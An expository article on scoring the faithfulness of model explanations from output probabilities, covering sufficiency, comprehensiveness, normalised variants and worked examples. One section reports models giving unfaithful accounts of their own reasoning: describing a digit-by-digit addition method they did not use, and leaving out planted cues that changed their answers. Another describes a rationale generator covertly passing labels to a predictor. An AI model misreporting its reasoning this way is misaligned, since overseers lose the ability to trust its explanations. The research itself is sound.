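# Measuring the faithfulness and usefulness of model explanations through output probabilities

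## What an explanation is and what can be measured about it

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is information given to a person about why the model produced that output. For a model that reads text, it may be a set of highlighted words, a sentence or two of justification, or a long passage of reasoning that the model writes before its answer. An explanation that helps a developer find faults can be useless to an auditor checking for bias or a fact-checker deciding whether to accept a verdict. Researchers have therefore defined several qualities of explanations and many ways to score them. Many of these scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. Researchers change the text that the explanation points to, run the model again, and measure how the probabilities change.

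### How a model assigns probabilities

A text classifier takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it this one: "Spielberg directs, and the ending is wonderful." One of the simplest designs, which Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use as their illustration, counts the words in the review, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. The total $s$ then becomes a probability:

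$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose "Spielberg" has a weight of 2.0, "wonderful" has a weight of 0.2, and every other word has a weight of 0. Then $s$ is 2.2 and the probability of "positive" is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for "negative". A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much longer calculation, but it ends similarly, with a raw score for each class and a function (the softmax) that turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

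A language model has no such short list of classes. It returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one, as the next token in the text. Getting a multiple-choice answer out of that takes extra steps, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out formally in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator appends a candidate answer $y$ to the question $x$, reads off the probability of each of the answer's tokens given everything before it, and adds the logarithms:

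$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. This rule favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. If a one-token answer has probability 0.30 and each token of a two-token answer has probability 0.50, the rule selects the short answer, by 0.30 to 0.25. A common correction divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens, which would select the long answer here even though the model is the same.

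Researchers must also choose what to score. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses two methods. One lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. The other shows the model only the question and scores the wording of each option. Such choices can change measured accuracy substantially. On a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was 50.1% correct when the answer's own wording completed the prompt and 72.4% correct when the prompt gave lettered options. Falcon-7B's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change.

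Even a well-chosen score may not match what the model does when it writes freely. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids relying on the probabilities of the answer's first token because they often diverge from the text the model goes on to produce. For many commercial models, evaluators cannot compute probability-based scores at all because the provider does not release the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore had to score open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by their generated text.

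### The answer, its probability, and the probability of the correct answer

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the model's top answer, the probability of that answer, and the probability of the correct answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) prints the raw figures for a number of examples. The task gives the model a text and a hypothesis and asks whether the text makes the hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), possibly true ("neutral") or definitely false ("contradiction"). In one example, the text describes a man "wearing blue" and the hypothesis is that a man is wearing something, so the correct answer is entailment. Llama 2 70B's top answer was neutral, with a probability of 53.7%. It gave the correct answer a probability of 31.1%, and contradiction 13.6%.

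Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. When the researchers inserted "shaky" before "man", the probability of entailment rose to 33.3% and that of neutral fell to 53.1%. The model had moved slightly towards the correct answer, but its accuracy on the example stayed at zero because neutral was still its top answer.

The probability of the top answer can also mislead in the opposite direction. For the text "Two men at a table having drinks" and the hypothesis "Two people are drinking", the model gave entailment 66.6%. With "insubordinate" inserted before "people", it gave contradiction 68.4% and entailment 1.5%. The highest probability alone would hide this change, because it rose by only 1.8 percentage points. A score that compares two versions of an input therefore has to follow one fixed class, and the choice between the class the model first predicted and the correct class matters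 a good deal.

A smaller wrinkle is that the three figures in the first example add up to 98.4%, not 100%. The rest presumably sits on tokens that are not among the three labels. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, separate the correct answer's probability over the whole vocabulary from its probability among the available choices:

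$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p^{\text{vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p^{\text{vocab}}(\text{choice}_i)}$$

Here, dividing by the total probability of the available choices only changes 31.1% to 31.6%, but across many models the two measures behave quite differently. On the same science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's vocabulary probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After the division, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy tracked compute even less well. The denominator includes the wrong choices, whose probabilities also change. The correct answer can therefore become more probable while the model still picks a wrong one that gained more.

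### Forms of explanation

The most basic form gives each word an importance score. In the simple film-review classifier, the weights can serve as these scores, with 2.0 for "Spielberg" and 0.2 for "wonderful". A large network has no single number that measures a word's importance, so researchers estimate one. They can delete a word and watch the output. In the example, the output drops from 0.90 to 0.55 without "Spielberg" but only to 0.88 without "wonderful". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several other families of method. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the word's internal representation shifts slightly. Some fit a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour near the input, and others average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Scores for single words miss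 the effects of combinations, such as "not" followed by "boring", so some methods score pairs of words or pairs of phrases instead.

A rationale is a subset of the input, usually words or sentences, marked as the basis for the prediction. One way to produce a rationale is to keep the parts of the input with the highest importance scores. Another is to train one model to select text and a second to classify using only that text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark around rationales, using seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. One of these datasets consists of 2,000 film reviews. A person asked to mark the Spielberg review would probably choose "the ending is wonderful", while a method that followed the classifier's weights would choose "Spielberg".

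A written explanation uses ordinary sentences and can bring in things that are not in the input at all. For the review it might read: "The review is positive because the reviewer calls the ending wonderful." Its place in the sequence matters. In predict-then-explain, the model produces an answer $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$ and then an explanation $z$ from both; in explain-then-predict, it writes $z$ first and the answer follows from $x$ and $z$ together:

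$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \quad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x), \quad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, belongs to the second type. The order of explanation and answer can change the answer. In Siegel and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B got 85.5% of the entailment questions right when it answered first and 74.9% when it explained first. On a test of common sense, it did slightly better when it explained first (98.5% against 97.7%).

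### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definitions that most later work cites. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Agreement between a model's rationale and one marked by a human annotator is evidence of plausibility only, because the annotator may know why a movie review is positive, for example, but doesn't know how the classifier processed it.

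In their survey of the field's formulas, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Subhash and colleagues use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but it can also refer more narrowly to sufficiency and comprehensiveness together, two scores that compare output probabilities with the rationale kept and with it removed.

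The Spielberg review shows that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. If we add a second component to the classifier and train it on explanations written by people, it may produce the sentence about the wonderful ending. That sentence is plausible, and it is useful because a reader who sees it will correctly label the review "positive". But it is not faithful, because the word "wonderful" contributed only 0.02 to the probability, while the director's name contributed 0.35. Suppose the next review is "Spielberg directs, and the ending is dreadful." If "dreadful" has a weight of -0.2, the classifier returns "positive" at 0.86, but a reader who believed the first explanation would have predicted "negative". Highlighting "Spielberg" in the first review would have been faithful. Most readers would have found it silly, but a developer could have found the fault from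 it at once.

The weights above are invented, but when Wang and Culotta fitted such a classifier to real review sentences, "spielberg" was a strongly positive word, and the name of the action star Steven Seagal counted against a film more heavily than the word "failure". Larger models need a separate check, because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to rewrite examples, removing a suspicious pattern but keeping the meaning, and then measured how much the classifier's probabilities shifted. On an entailment task, the network BERT depended on 9 of 10 candidate patterns. They found no exploited patterns on sentiment, so a modern sentiment classifier may well ignore the director's name.

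An explanation can be useful even if it makes no sense. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

### Reflecting the decision and driving it

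When a model writes text before answering, its answer may also depend on that text. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects the model's decision process, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the prediction causally depend on the generated text. An explanation written after the answer can only have explanatory faithfulness, because it comes too late to affect the answer.

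One clear failure of the explanatory kind involves arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the account of this case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

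Either dependence or reflection can also occur without the other when the reasoning precedes the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the probability of a model's final answer as they added its reasoning one step at a time. They also planted cues in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at cases where the cue changed the answer. In some models trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, the probability of the cued answer climbed as the reasoning went on, so the reasoning influenced the answer, but it never acknowledged the cue. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the probability was often high from the start and stayed flat, so the reasoning had little effect on the answer, even where it credited the cue.

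Barez and colleagues nonetheless combine both properties in one standard. They call a chain of thought faithful only if the conclusion depends on its steps, the text discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. That standard is defensible for a medical or legal system, but failing it does not show which part was unmet. The results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues are a good reason to measure the parts separately.

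Disclosure is the most contested requirement. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation in words is compressed and cannot list every influence, so one that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. This objection has some force for minor influences but seems weaker when the omitted cue alone changed the answer.

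### Why there is no answer key

One can check an explanation of the toy classifier against its weights, but nobody can do this for a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot replace this check, because people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong would not need the explanations. Labels from annotators do not help either, because they record what the model should have relied on, while an explanation must also account for wrong predictions. Sun describes recent attempts to build answer keys from expert-annotated reasoning or from tasks designed so that the output reveals which intermediate steps must have occurred, but these keys hold only for the tasks they were made for. For all other tasks, researchers must infer faithfulness from indirect tests.

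Every indirect test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete or keep highlighted words rely on this third assumption, but the words in "not boring" do not contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions. They expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which a given method fails, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying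 the sentiment of film reviews but unreliable for answering questions.

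## Scoring a highlighted rationale by the change in output probability

To grade how faithful a rationale is, researchers usually measure changes in the probability of the class the model predicted. If the highlighted words led the model to its output, this probability should stay high when only those words are kept and fall when they are removed. Sufficiency measures how well the probability holds up in the first case, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls in the second.

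### From training conditions to scores

Both terms started out as conditions for training a model. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, worked with pairs of neural networks: a generator picks words out of a text, and a predictor has to classify the text from those words alone. Write $X$ for the text, $R$ for the chosen words, $R^c$ for the words left behind and $Y$ for the correct label. Sufficiency then requires that the chosen words predict the label as well as the whole text does:

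$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$$

Comprehensiveness requires that the leftover words be clearly less informative. With $H$ for entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains, and $h$ for a fixed margin, the condition is:

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$$

Yu and colleagues added a condition they called compactness, which limits how many words are chosen and how many separate stretches they form. They point out that without this condition, the whole text would trivially satisfy the sufficiency condition.

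Comprehensiveness guards against a generator that passes the label to the predictor in code, which it can do because it reads the whole text and can work out the label itself. Suppose it picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from a single word, even though that word doesn't explain the label. The comprehensiveness condition fails in this case because the label can still be predicted from the leftover text. Yu and colleagues saw something similar with a review that called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross". One generator chose only a full stop, "looks", and the word "no" twice. They then added a third network that tried to predict the label from the leftover words, and trained the generator to make that network fail. The generator then chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no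 lacing".

DeYoung and colleagues, in building ERASER, turned these conditions into scores for a single prediction by a model that someone has already trained. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class the model predicts from the full input $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without it:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{drop} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

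ERASER defines "sufficiency" as the drop itself, so lower is better. The sufficiency figures below are 1 minus the drop, so higher is better.

The scores differ from the original conditions in three ways. The same model processes every version of the text, rather than a new predictor trained on the leftover words. Both scores use the probability of the class the model predicted, even when that class is wrong. DeYoung and colleagues define no counterpart to compactness, so neither score penalises a long rationale.

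Either difference can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model gave its prediction a higher probability after the rationale was removed, which is evidence against the rationale being the reason for the prediction. A negative drop means that the model gave its prediction a higher probability from the rationale alone than from the full text. This happened with one method on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where the probability of the predicted answer was on average 0.154 higher with the rationale alone than with the full passage.

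DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for systems that select words and then classify from the selection alone. They regarded such systems as faithful by construction, since the classifier cannot use any other words. The case of the first and last words suggests that these systems are not always faithful. The classifier used only the chosen word, but the generator that chose it had processed the whole text and had in effect already determined the classification.

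### How many words to highlight

When a rationale comes from importance scores, someone has to decide where it ends. DeYoung and colleagues first cut the ranking at the average length of the rationales people had marked in the same dataset. The cut-off is convenient but arbitrary, and a method could look good at one length and poor at another. They therefore also averaged over several lengths, following a procedure that other researchers had devised for images. They deleted the top 1% of words, then the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the falls in probability:

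$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \left[ p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r_k) \right]$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of cut-offs (five), and $r_k$ contains the highest-ranked words up to cut-off $k$. The step $k=0$ deletes nothing, so it adds zero to the sum. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40, the score is 1.00 divided by 6, or 0.17. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the probability is plotted against the share of words deleted, a quick fall leaves a large area above the curve. The average for sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that the model receives only the top-ranked words at each step.

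A figure like 0.17 is hard to interpret on its own, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings. On film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.670. LIME, which fits a small readable model around each input, scored 0.187 and 0.907. Rankings by attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, scored 0.129 and 0.903. Although attention's rationales were less comprehensive than LIME's on these reviews, they were more plausible, in that they agreed much better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect).

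Comparing a method with random rankings also shows whether its score differs much from chance. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random rankings had 0.034. On E-SNLI, a set of entailment questions, attention had a sufficiency of 0.417, below the 0.513 for random rankings.

### The null difference

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, kept the two scores between 0 and 1 by treating negative differences as zero:

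$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\right)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)\right)$$

This discards the information in a negative value, though on their own data Carton and colleagues found that it made little practical difference.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.80 on the rationale alone, 0.55 on the review without the rationale, and 0.50 on an empty input. Sufficiency is $1 - (0.90 - 0.80) = 0.90$, and comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35$. The two scores have different ranges, so the lower comprehensiveness doesn't mean the rationale did badly on that test. An empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 0.60, and removing every word of the review would give a comprehensiveness of only 0.40, so 0.35 is close to the top of its range.

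Carton and colleagues call the gap between the full and the empty input the null difference:

$$\text{NullDiff} = \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing)\right)$$

In the example it is 0.40. They use it to stretch both scores onto a common scale, where $\text{Suff}(\varnothing)$ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale:

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff} - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)} = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.40} = 0.75$$

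$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}}{\text{NullDiff}} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 0.875$$

When no difference is negative, these formulas give fractions of the rise in probability produced by the full text. Here the full text raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.90. The rationale alone produces three quarters of that rise, and deleting the rationale from the text removes seven eighths of it.

The simple classifier of the Spielberg review is a good check because its weights are known. Its output probability is 0.90 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one. With "Spielberg" as the rationale, normalised sufficiency is 0.95 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.88. With "the ending is wonderful", they are 0.12 and 0.05. Both scores correctly rank "Spielberg" higher. Without the baseline, the raw sufficiency of 0.65 for "the ending is wonderful" might have seemed fairly good.

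The sufficiency of a rationale is 1 minus the comprehensiveness of the rest of the text. For example, the sufficiency of "Spielberg" and the comprehensiveness of "every word except Spielberg" both depend on how the output probability changes when only "Spielberg" is left. Reporting both scores for one rationale therefore shows how much the probability falls without the highlighted words and how much it falls without the others.

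### The whole text and the empty rationale

A method could highlight the entire review. In the example with a full-text probability of 0.90, the rationale alone is then the full review, so sufficiency is 1.00. Removing it leaves the empty input, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. Normalising raises comprehensiveness to 1.00, so the explanation gets the highest possible scores even though it gives the reader no information.

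The scores also fail to penalize milder padding. In the Spielberg classifier, adding "directs, and the" to the rationale changes neither score because those words have weights of zero. Yu and colleagues anticipated the problem and addressed it through compactness, and Carton and colleagues likewise name the whole text as the extreme case of irrelevant highlighting. A practical remedy is to compare rationales only at equal lengths. The area over the perturbation curve does this by scoring a ranking of words at fixed cut-offs, so a method cannot gain by highlighting more. However, the score then no longer reflects whether the method chose a suitable number of words to highlight.

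The opposite case comes from a dataset of comments by Wikipedia editors, in which the model has to decide whether a comment contains a personal attack. Annotators marked the attacking words, so the correct rationale was usually empty for a harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." The model had learned to predict "no attack" by default, even for an empty input. The empty rationale for this comment therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971. Its comprehensiveness was 0.0 because removing an empty rationale leaves the input unchanged.

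Normalising corrects this. An empty rationale has a normalised sufficiency of 0 by definition, so the 0.971 becomes 0, in line with the comprehensiveness. Across the dataset, raw sufficiency was higher for "no attack" than for "attack", although the "no attack" rationales covered less than 5% of the words on average. After normalising, Carton and colleagues found that these rationales were barely more informative than an empty text.

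A score of 0 may not be right for this explanation. If the model predicts "no attack" by default, then "nothing in this comment mattered" is a fair account of its prediction. The normalised score gives an empty rationale no credit, even when nothing should have been highlighted.

The repair also divides by the null difference, which can be tiny. For the comment above it is 0.029, so a rationale that moved the probability by 0.01 would have a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.34. If the predicted class is less likely on the full text than on an empty input, the null difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose the model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.97 on an empty input and 0.80 on a rude but tolerable comment. The prediction is still "no attack", but the formula cannot score any rationale for it.

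### How rationales marked by people score

The scores grew up alongside another way of judging rationales, which is to compare them with words marked by people. Carton and colleagues put the two together and asked how the human rationales themselves would score. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER:

| Dataset | Task | Average words per text | Average share marked | Meant to cover all the evidence |
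|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19.1% | Yes |
| SST | Judge the sentiment of short film-review snippets | 19 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Movie | Judge the sentiment of full film reviews | 774 | 11.3% | No |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 322 | 22.9% | Yes |
| FEVER | Decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim | 321 | 24.0% | No |
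| E-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 21 | 25.2% | Yes |

The rationales for SST come only indirectly from people, who had rated the sentiment of individual phrases. The researchers then used a rule to pick out the phrases with the strongest ratings. For WikiAttack, only 1,049 of about 116,000 comments had rationales.

They trained four kinds of model on each dataset. Logistic regression, which the Spielberg classifier also uses, gives each word one weight. A random forest combines many decision trees. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word, and RoBERTa is a much larger network that its developers had already trained on a lot of general text. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall.

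Human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness was between about 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa and very low with the two older kinds of model. The scores also did not correspond to the instructions given to annotators. The Movie rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, although nobody had asked those annotators to mark all the evidence.

Some low scores occurred because annotators left out relevant words. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator didn't mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. Sufficiency was a perfect 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the remaining insult was enough for the model to still classify the comment as abusive.

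Carton and colleagues blame the measure for a different example. One sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch, another has him "laying" down on it, and the annotator marked just those two words. Sufficiency was 0.002 and comprehensiveness 0.999. They consider the rationale truly sufficient and the model at fault for not having learned that the words conflict. That is a good reason not to blame the annotator, but as a verdict on faithfulness the low score seems right: the two words did not suffice for this model. (A fragment of two words is also unlike anything in the training data, which is a separate problem.)

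Human rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets. This is more likely to result from how sufficiency is calculated than from the weaker models relying on the same evidence as people while the best model relies on something else. On SST, logistic regression often gave its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If the probability is 0.60 with the full text and 0.50 with an empty text, it can fall by only 0.10, so an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.90. If a more confident model gives 0.99 with the full text and 0.50 with an empty text, the probability can fall by 0.49, and the same empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.51.

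Normalising removed the weaker models' apparent lead, as this account would predict. But it also gave logistic regression very high sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on SST, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the same small null differences. The marked words may well account for most of what little the model took from the text, but the high scores are not good evidence that the model matches human reasoning better, because a shift of a few hundredths can decide the result.

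Normalising also changed comparisons between classes. On FEVER, removing the marked evidence lowered the probability much more when the model had predicted "refutes" than when it had predicted "supports". This gap largely disappeared after normalising, so it had come from the model's default leaning. A similar gap, which the default leaning cannot explain, remained on Movie and MultiRC. Carton and colleagues suggest that it comes from the meaning of the tasks together with how the model learned them.

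They also tracked the normalised scores while RoBERTa was training. Its accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing, noticeably so for sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness did not peak when accuracy did. Most of the changes were modest, but explanation methods often differ by only a few hundredths in published studies, and a difference of that size could depend on when the researchers stopped training.

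Some rationales with low scores were still useful to the model. On some datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the rationale alone than with the full text.

### Deleting parts of a rationale

Two numbers cannot show whether a rationale contains padding, or whether it repeats itself. Carton and colleagues therefore deleted a random 5% of the rationale's words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, repeating each step several times. At each step the deleted words return to the rest of the text for the comprehensiveness measurement. Plotting the average normalised scores gives two "fidelity curves", and the combination of their shapes is meant to show what the rationale is like:

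| Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls fast | Falls fast | Brevity: each word matters by itself |
| Falls slowly | Falls fast | Redundancy: several words do the same job |
| Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Irrelevance: many words do nothing |
| Falls fast | Falls slowly | Dependency: the words work only in combination |

Redundancy occurs when, for example, a comment contains two insults, either of which is enough for the model to predict "attack". If the rationale contains both and we remove one from it, the other still supports the prediction, so sufficiency stays high. But the removed insult is now in the rest of the text, where it also supports the prediction, so comprehensiveness falls sharply. Dependency has the opposite effect. If the model needs two sentences together to answer a question, removing either one makes the rationale insufficient, but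 comprehensiveness stays high because the removed sentence doesn't help the model without the other.

The three datasets of single texts, Movie, WikiAttack and SST, showed the pattern for redundancy, which is plausible because a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once. MultiRC and E-SNLI mostly showed dependency. MultiRC's questions are designed to require two to four sentences each, so its result matches what was already known about the data. Both of FEVER's curves fell quickly, which indicates brevity under the table's scheme, although Carton and colleagues call it irrelevance in their discussion of FEVER.

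Curves that plot average sufficiency and comprehensiveness against the share of a rationale deleted are poor at distinguishing a rationale padded with useless words from one in which every word contributes. Suppose one word in a ten-word rationale accounts for the whole prediction. Deleting half the words at random removes that word half the time, so the average normalised sufficiency falls to 0.5. If each of the ten words instead contributes a tenth, deleting half of them also lowers it to 0.5. The comprehensiveness curves coincide in the same way. The nine useless words don't affect the averages because the curves track the share of the rationale deleted, not the number of words. Individual trials would show the difference, because the padded rationale scores either 0 or 1 each time, while the compact one always scores 0.5. The curves are more convincing at revealing redundancy and dependency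 between words, which do make the average curves nonlinear.

### Comparing one model with another

Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful when comparing these scores across models, and they recommend normalising them. Their baseline corrects for how much the model's output changes between the full and the empty text, but not for how the model combines words to produce that change. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use four toy models in *Normalized AOPC* to show why this matters.

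Two toy models each output a weighted sum of four inputs, which are either present (1) or absent (0). The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the weights are a perfectly faithful explanation. If we start with all the inputs present and delete them from the heaviest to the lightest, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

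Combinations have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues built a model that needs either input of a pair and a model that needs both:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

They tried every order of deletion. The average fall lies between 0.325 and 0.6 for the "or" model, because deleting one input of a pair doesn't change the output, and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the "and" model. So the worst ranking for the "and" model gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best ranking for the "or" model. The null difference is 1.0 in every toy model here, so dividing by it wouldn't change the scores.

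Their solution is to find the lowest and highest average fall that any ranking could achieve for a given model and input, and to place the actual score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

Trying every order of the words is impractical beyond about a dozen words, so for longer texts the method uses beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising candidates at each step. With BERT, a text of 100 words or word fragments took about a minute on a specialised processor, and one of 512 took about ten minutes. The search had to keep far more candidates at each step for news articles than for reviews.

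The limits differ between real networks as well. On short reviews from the website Yelp, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly the best possible for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models without correction. They tested twelve networks and eight explanation methods, and measured how well the rankings before and after normalising agreed, using a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For comprehensiveness on news articles, agreement was 0.25 when ranking models and 0.90 when ranking explanation methods within a model. On most of the other datasets, normalising also changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods.

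A researcher who only wants to know which of several methods is best for one model can therefore usually skip the normalising, as Edin and colleagues advise. Both kinds of normalising subtract a constant and divide by a positive one, so they cannot change the order of the methods for a single prediction (cutting scores off at 0 or 1 can at most create ties). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use this preservation of order to test whether two formulas express the same criterion.

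Normalising can change which method scores higher on average over many predictions. Suppose the null differences of two inputs are 0.80 and 0.05. Method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 on the first input and 0.01 on the second, and method B has 0.50 and 0.04. A has the higher raw average, 0.305 to 0.270. After dividing each score by the input's null difference, B has the higher average, 0.71 to 0.48, because the second input, where the model's output barely changed, now counts as much as the first. Neither average is the correct one. A study that reports only one has chosen how much each input counts, and reporting the null differences as well would help readers.

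### What current work does

Researchers have not agreed on whether to normalise these scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) were among the early adopters, and in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* they scored their rationales with both of Carton and colleagues' normalised measures. Their method picks the length of each rationale separately, by trying every length up to a limit and keeping the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. It did very well on comprehensiveness, but that score is also computed by deleting words, which gives the method an advantage.

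Much of the work from 2026 still uses raw differences. Shanklin and colleagues give ERASER's original definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the standard ones. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, also uses the raw falls in probability, alongside versions that weight words instead of deleting them. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), on explanations across languages, replaces words with a placeholder and counts high sufficiency as good, whereas *Disagreeing Rationales* counts it as bad. Anyone comparing figures across studies therefore has to check the sign first. Sun counts how often the predicted class changes, averaged over rationale lengths, instead of using probabilities. This avoids the problem with low-confidence models, but an empty rationale for a default class would still count as sufficient because the prediction stays the same.

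Other recent studies do correct for the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports Edin and colleagues' normalised measure next to raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness for six language models, though on only seven prompts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two scores that are divided by the effect of blanking out the whole input, a correction similar to the null difference. The scores measure how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifts when words are blanked out at random, each with a probability that depends on its importance score.

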